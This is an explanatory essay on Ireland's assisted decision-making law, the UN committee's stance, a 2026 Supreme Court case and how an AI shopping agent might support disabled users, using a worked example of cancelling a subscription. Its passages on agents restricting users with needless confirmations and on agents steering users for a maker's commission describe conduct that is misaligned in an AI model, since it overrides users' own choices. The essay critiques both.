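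Governments and the committee disagree about whether some substitute decisions remain necessary. In August 2026 Ireland told the committee that it would keep its reservation, a statement limiting what it accepts in the treaty, and still allow such decisions where "necessary", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026). The committee has also kept its position. Disability Insider reports that it recently urged a government drafting a civil code to end substitute decision-making and compulsory financial management.

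The best argument for exceptions is that some people express no wishes that anyone can make out. Someone has to decide about surgery for an unconscious patient, and calling that decision an interpretation of the patient's wishes may hide who made it. People in a mental health crisis may also insist on something they would reject a month later. The argument against exceptions is that courts and families may come to use them routinely, because taking over is quicker than giving support.

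Both sides accept that someone must act for an unconscious patient. They disagree about whether a court may override a clearly expressed wish. This seldom matters for groceries or subscriptions, because a person who asks an agent for something has usually expressed a wish already.

### The Irish Act's guiding principles

Ireland used to make people wards of court under an 1871 lunacy law, and treated them as unable to decide anything. St Michael's House, an Irish disability organisation, called this an "all or nothing" approach. The law that replaced wardship came into force on 26 April 2023, and the Law Reform Commission's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2015) gives its text with later amendments.

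Under the Act, a person lacks capacity for a decision only if they can't do one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to choose, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision. Understanding an explanation in pictures is enough, and so is communicating through assistive technology. Someone who retains the information only briefly can still have capacity, so the woman with dementia may be able to choose oranges even if she has forgotten them ten minutes later. Being unable to decide about selling her house doesn't mean she can't decide about fruit, or about the house on a better day.

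The UN committee rejects even this kind of test. It argues that authorities apply such tests in a discriminatory way and that nobody can accurately assess the inner workings of another person's mind. This is even harder for an agent, which may have only a few typed words to go on.

Section 8 of the Act, as the Law Reform Commission sets it out, contains principles for courts, appointed helpers and healthcare professionals. The main ones are:

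- Presume that the person has capacity until someone shows otherwise.
- Take all practicable steps to help them decide before concluding that they can't.
- Don't treat an unwise decision as proof that they can't decide.
- Intervene only when necessary, restrict their freedom as little as possible, and keep the intervention proportionate to the significance and urgency of the matter.
- Help them take part, and give effect to their "past and present will and preferences" as far as practicable.

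The last principle doesn't rank past and present wishes. If the woman has ordered oat milk for years and now asks for cow's milk, an agent that relies on her history may treat the request as a slip. For a choice this minor, it should follow the present request and perhaps mention her usual oat milk. If she once explained that cow's milk makes her seriously ill, the agent should remind her of that and make sure the new request isn't a mistake.

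A helper must also act in good faith and "for the benefit of the relevant person". Someone who is sure he knows what is good for that person could use this phrase to bring back the best-interests standard. That would be hard to reconcile with the duty to give effect to the person's wishes and with the rule on unwise decisions.

### Three levels of support

The Act provides three levels of support, overseen by a public official, the Director of the Decision Support Service.

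| | Decision-making assistant | Co-decision-maker | Decision-making representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the helper | The person | The person | A court |
| Who decides | The person | The person and the helper jointly | The representative, on matters in the court's order |
| What the helper does | Obtains and explains information, helps the person express the decision and tries to see it carried out | The same, and discusses alternatives and likely outcomes | Decides for the person, following the guiding principles |
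| Reports | No regular report | Yearly report to the Director, which the person must approve | Reports to the Director |

A decision-making assistant suits someone who can decide once another person has explained the matter. The assistant may never decide for them, and the law treats the decision as entirely the person's own. Either of them can end the arrangement at any time.

A co-decision-maker must be a relative or friend whom the person trusts. The agreement takes effect only when the Director registers it. The application must include a statement from a doctor or other healthcare professional, two character references and an explanation of why a decision-making assistant would not be enough. Close relatives have five weeks to object. The Director reviews the agreement after about a year and then at least every three years. The co-decision-maker's yearly report must list every transaction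 the agreement covers.

The person and the co-decision-maker make decisions jointly, but they don't have equal power. The co-decision-maker has to go along with the person's wishes unless serious harm to the person or someone else is reasonably foreseeable. He can't block a holiday just because he thinks it costs too much. But any decision the agreement covers is void if the person makes it alone, so an agent could cancel a contract at a user's clear request and the cancellation would have no legal effect. During setup, the agent should ask whether anyone makes money decisions jointly with the user.

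A representative takes over only the matters named in the court's order. The representative is ideally a relative or trusted friend, as Family Carers Ireland's *Carers and Capacity FAQs* explains, but the court can appoint someone from the Director's panel if nobody is suitable.

Anyone can complain to the Director in writing, for example that an assistant has gone beyond the agreement or that someone used pressure to obtain it. The Director has three months to decide on a complaint, extendable to nine, and can also investigate without one. A court can then remove the assistant. Using fraud, coercion or undue influence to force someone into an assistance agreement carries up to five years in prison and a €50,000 fine. Coercion includes making a place in a residential centre depend on the agreement. A centre's owners and staff can't become a resident's assistant or co-decision-maker unless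 they are close family.

These rules are better at preventing crude pressure than subtle influence. A brother who explains only the options he likes may not break any obvious rule, but the person he is helping may never hear of the others. An agent that reads out three of eight sparkling waters can influence a shopper in the same way.

### A ward whose wishes went missing

In October 2026 the Irish Supreme Court gave its first judgment on the Act. The case concerned a woman born in 1996, whom the judge called Ava. She has schizophrenia, autism and a learning disability, and became a ward of court in 2022. When the High Court ended her wardship, it appointed someone from the Director's panel as her representative for welfare, property and affairs.

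Ava's half-sister, who wanted to be her representative for welfare decisions, appealed. The lawyer who brought the application had legal aid in Ava's name but took instructions only from the official responsible for her as a ward. That official wanted a representative from the panel. The half-sister argued that Ava wanted her father to represent her, according to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*. She also objected that the order covered broad categories instead of identifying the decisions Ava needed help with.

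The Supreme Court held that Ava did not need a separate lawyer and, as a ward, could not instruct one. But the official had to make sure, as far as possible, that someone found out what Ava wanted and told the court. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) reproduces the judge's summary of these duties. The High Court will now hear the application again.

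An agent could overlook someone's wishes in the same way, even if nobody means harm. A daughter might type, "Cancel Dad's film subscription, he never uses it." If the agent acts for her father, it should treat her message as information about what he might want, then ask him. If she had legal authority over his money, she could give the instruction herself, but the Act would still require her to give effect to his wishes as far as practicable.

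### Uptake, outcomes and abuse

People in Ireland use the lighter forms of support much less than the heaviest. In 2024 the Decision Support Service received notice of 49 assistance agreements and registered 60 co-decision-making agreements, compared with 705 representation orders, according to the Mental Health Commission's *Annual Report 2024*. Representation orders made up 87% of the total.

This doesn't mean that 87% of people who need help have someone deciding for them, because much everyday help never becomes a formal agreement. The Irish Pharmacy Union's *Commencement of the Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* explains that the service presents the framework as something to use only when required. Courts also have to discharge the remaining wards, which probably raises the number of representation orders. By the end of 2025, independent advocates had supported 49 wards through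 that process, according to the National Advocacy Service's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Some people may not know that support exists. Kehitysvammaliitto's *Tuetun päätöksenteon palvelu tunnetaan heikosti* (2026) reports that Finland's supported decision-making service is poorly known.

The service received 30 complaints in 2024, a year with more than 2,200 new arrangements, including powers of attorney. The complaint count is a poor guide to the extent of abuse, because some complaints may be unfounded and a person whose helper controls their phone and post may have no way to complain.

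There is even less evidence on whether the arrangements improve people's lives. An independent review found the Director's role effective, according to gov.ie's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report*, but the review examined the office, not outcomes for the people it serves. The Mental Health Commission, which runs the service, commissioned the review. A wider review of the Act is due within five years of the Act's start and will focus on the experiences of people who use it.

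The American legal scholars Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell warned in 2013 that there was little research on how supported decision-making works in practice. They could not yet rule out that the practice might disempower disabled people by making undue influence easier. Developers of AI agents should take that warning seriously, because software described as a supporter can still steer people.

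### Dignity of risk

Families and care staff often restrict people to protect them. In 1972 the writer Robert Perske argued that this can also harm them, because people learn and achieve things by taking chances, including some that go badly. He called for a "dignity of risk" and warned of "crippling indignity in safety". He meant prudent risks, not ones certain to end in disaster. The Irish rule on unwise decisions gives legal force to part of this idea.

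Suppose a man with an intellectual disability has €100 until Thursday and wants a €60 concert ticket. The agent should tell him that he would have €40 left for food and bus fares. If he still wants the ticket, the agent should buy it without asking him to justify the choice, because other customers who overspend on concerts don't have to.

Developers have reasons to be more cautious than this. A relative may call to complain about a bad purchase, but hardly anyone complains when an agent talks someone out of buying a ticket. An agent also restricts a disabled customer when it asks him to confirm four times what others confirm once, even though each question seems harmless.

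But dignity of risk doesn't excuse the agent's own errors. When the man chose to risk running short of money, he didn't also accept the risk that the agent would buy a ticket for the wrong city. He needs the usual safeguards against such mistakes, and probably better ones if he is unlikely to notice the mistakes himself.

The rule for co-decision-makers offers a sensible limit. The agent could carry out a risky request unless serious harm is reasonably foreseeable. If it refuses, it should tell the user and offer to involve someone they trust, rather than quietly buying a cheaper ticket instead. The threshold for serious harm has to be high, because a company worried about lawsuits could otherwise apply the term to almost any expense.

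### Cancelling a subscription

Declan, an invented user with an intellectual disability, pays €14.99 a month for a film service called Starfilm. On 5 December he tells his agent, "Stop Starfilm, it keeps taking my money." His sister Aoife is his decision-making assistant, and there is no co-decision-making agreement. The Act doesn't apply to the agent, but a human assistant's duties fit the task well:

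| A human assistant's duty | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Help obtain information | Finds the price, the next payment date and the cancellation terms |
| Explain it | Describes what happens if Declan cancels, stays or does nothing |
| Find out what he wants and help him communicate it | Checks whether he wants to leave or only to pay less |
| Help him make and express the decision | Gives him time and lets him speak, type or use pictures |
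| Try to see it carried out | Cancels, waits for Starfilm's confirmation and later checks for another charge |

The third row matters because "stop it taking my money" could mean several things. Declan may want to keep the films and pay less, or he may think that an earlier payment was a mistake. The Act counts the foreseeable consequences of each available choice, and of not choosing, as relevant information. The agent could write:

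> You pay Starfilm €14.99 every month.
>
> If you stop Starfilm, you can watch films until Sunday 20 December. Then the films stop and the payments stop.
>
> If you do nothing, you pay €14.99 again on 20 December.
>
> You can join again later.
>
> Buttons: [Stop Starfilm] [Keep Starfilm] [Hear it again] [Ask Aoife]

W3C's guidance on cognitive and learning disabilities recommends familiar words, short blocks of text and processes that don't rely on memory. The message therefore repeats the service's name on the buttons, so Declan doesn't need to remember what "Cancel" refers to. That word would also be confusing because it means "go back" on many screens.

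The agent then has to check whether the user understood its explanation. "Do you understand?" is a poor question because people tend to say yes, especially to someone who seems to be in charge. Doctors and nurses often use a method called teach-back, asking patients to explain something in their own words. The agent could say, "I want to check that I explained this well. What happens to your films if you stop Starfilm?"

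If Declan answers, "No films after that Sunday, and no paying," he has understood. If he answers, "They get cheaper," the agent should explain again differently, perhaps with a calendar that shows films up to the 20th and none afterwards. A wrong answer may only mean that the explanation was bad, so the agent shouldn't conclude from it that Declan can't decide.

In teach-back, Declan might repeat the agent's sentence without understanding it, or understand it but be unable to put it into words. In the second case, he could arrange pictures of what will happen or choose between two calendars. A language model may also infer too much from a vague answer, so the agent should use his answer only to decide whether to explain again, and should not cancel until he presses the button. Teach-back, like the tests of authorship for communication aids, is worth the effort only for important choices.

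When Declan presses "Stop Starfilm", the website may offer him three months at €7.50 a month. The agent shouldn't accept the offer for him, but it shouldn't hide the offer either, because he complained about the money. It can tell him once, "You can stay for €7.50 a month. After three months it costs €14.99 again." It should leave out pressure tactics such as the countdown clock and "Are you sure you want to lose everything?" If he finds such offers confusing, he can tell the agent to decline them in future.

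If Declan still seems unsure after several explanations, the agent should leave the subscription alone and offer to ask Aoife or come back to it the next day. He will pay again on the 20th, so the agent should remind him before then. More caution would make sense if he wanted to cancel a telephone line that also connects his emergency alarm.

Once Starfilm confirms the cancellation, the agent saves a note that Declan can read or hear:

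> On 5 December you stopped Starfilm. You said, "No films after that Sunday, and no paying." Starfilm sent an email to say yes. You can watch until 20 December.

The note will help on the 21st, when Declan may wonder where his films have gone. If he chooses to show it to Aoife, she can also see that he made the decision. A few days later, the agent should check his bank account for another Starfilm payment. If it finds one, it should tell him and offer to ask for a refund.

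### An AI system in the supporter's role

An AI system can't hold any of the three roles in Irish law. A decision-making assistant has to be a person aged 18 or over, and a co-decision-maker must also be a relative or friend. The guiding principles don't bind an agent or the company behind it. If Aoife uses an agent to help Declan, she still has her own duties under the Act.

Other laws do apply to the company. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban would cover some extreme abuses, but probably not an agent that gently steers Declan towards keeping a €14.99 subscription.

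An agent has advantages as a supporter. It can repeat an explanation ten times without becoming impatient, it is available at night, and it does not stand to inherit Declan's savings. People with dementia who live alone may have no relative to act as their supporter.

The agent's maker, however, may have a conflict of interest. If it earns a commission from Starfilm, it has a reason to make the half-price offer look attractive. Article 12 requires safeguards against such conflicts, and the simplest one here is for the maker to take no money from businesses its agent deals with for Declan. An agent also can't see that Declan looks upset or that someone behind him is telling him what to press, unless it has a camera, which would create a serious privacy problem.

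The trials with blind computer users and the feeding-robot studies can't show whether people with intellectual disabilities would keep control of an agent. A useful trial would give them small tasks, including some where the agent suggests something they don't want. Someone unconnected with the agent would then ask whether they got what they wanted and knew they could refuse. It should also compare the agent with a human helper, who may steer people just as much.

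### Who may see the agent's records

A daughter who can see her mother's orders may notice that her mother buys bread every day, or that a stranger has started receiving payments. The same access would show her that her mother has given money to another child or written to a lawyer about changing her will. If the daughter is stealing from her mother, the agent would be sending its warnings to her.

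British Columbia, in Canada, deals with this by having one person help and another check the helper. Under the province's Representation Agreement Act, a person can appoint a representative to help them make decisions or to act for them. If the agreement covers routine money matters, they usually have to name a monitor too, with exceptions such as when the representative is their spouse. The monitor can visit and talk with the person and ask to see the accounts. If the monitor suspects that the representative is breaking the rules and can't put it right, they report it to a public official.

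A monitor who knows the person may notice trouble long before a yearly report reaches the Irish Director. But a monitor may be the representative's close friend or may do nothing, and some people don't have two people they trust. The Irish system doesn't depend on finding a second volunteer, but it provides no regular check on assistants, and the reports it requires may not show how someone made a decision.

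An agent could combine the two approaches by giving people different access:

| Who | What they can see unless the person decides otherwise |
|---|---|
| The person | Everything, in a form they can use |
| A helper they chose | Tasks on which they asked for this helper's advice |
| A monitor they chose, who is not the helper | Alerts about unusual payments and changes to who has access |
| Other relatives and care staff | Nothing |

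The Irish Act also requires helpers to seek only the information they need for a decision, use it only for that purpose, keep it secure, and dispose of it safely when they no longer need it. To cancel Starfilm, the agent needs Declan's account and the relevant bank entries, not the rest of his email. After checking that the payments have stopped, it can delete its screenshots and keep only the short note.

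The Director keeps a record of everyone who inspects the register of co-decision-making agreements. An agent should likewise log everyone who views its own records and tell Declan in plain words, "Aoife looked at your Starfilm note on Monday." It should also explain what access means before he grants it, preferably when the person who wants it isn't in the room. The Irish rules similarly allow the Director to require that someone other than the proposed assistant explain the agreement.

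Declan must be able to withdraw anyone's access, but a coercive helper could make him withdraw the monitor's access. If he withdraws it, the agent could tell the monitor at once and continue sending only payment alerts for another week. This overrides his wishes during that week, so he should agree to the delay when he names the monitor. The agent also needs to let him ask for help without the request appearing in any record his helper can see.

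A complaint to the Director can take months, which is too slow if someone is emptying a bank account. If a helper adds himself as a new payee, the agent could hold the first payment for a day and alert the monitor, without having to decide whether the payment is theft or repayment for groceries. When there is no monitor, the alert could go to an advocate whom the person has agreed to involve, but advocates have limited time. The National Advocacy Service reports that 10% more people sought its help in 2025 than in 2024.
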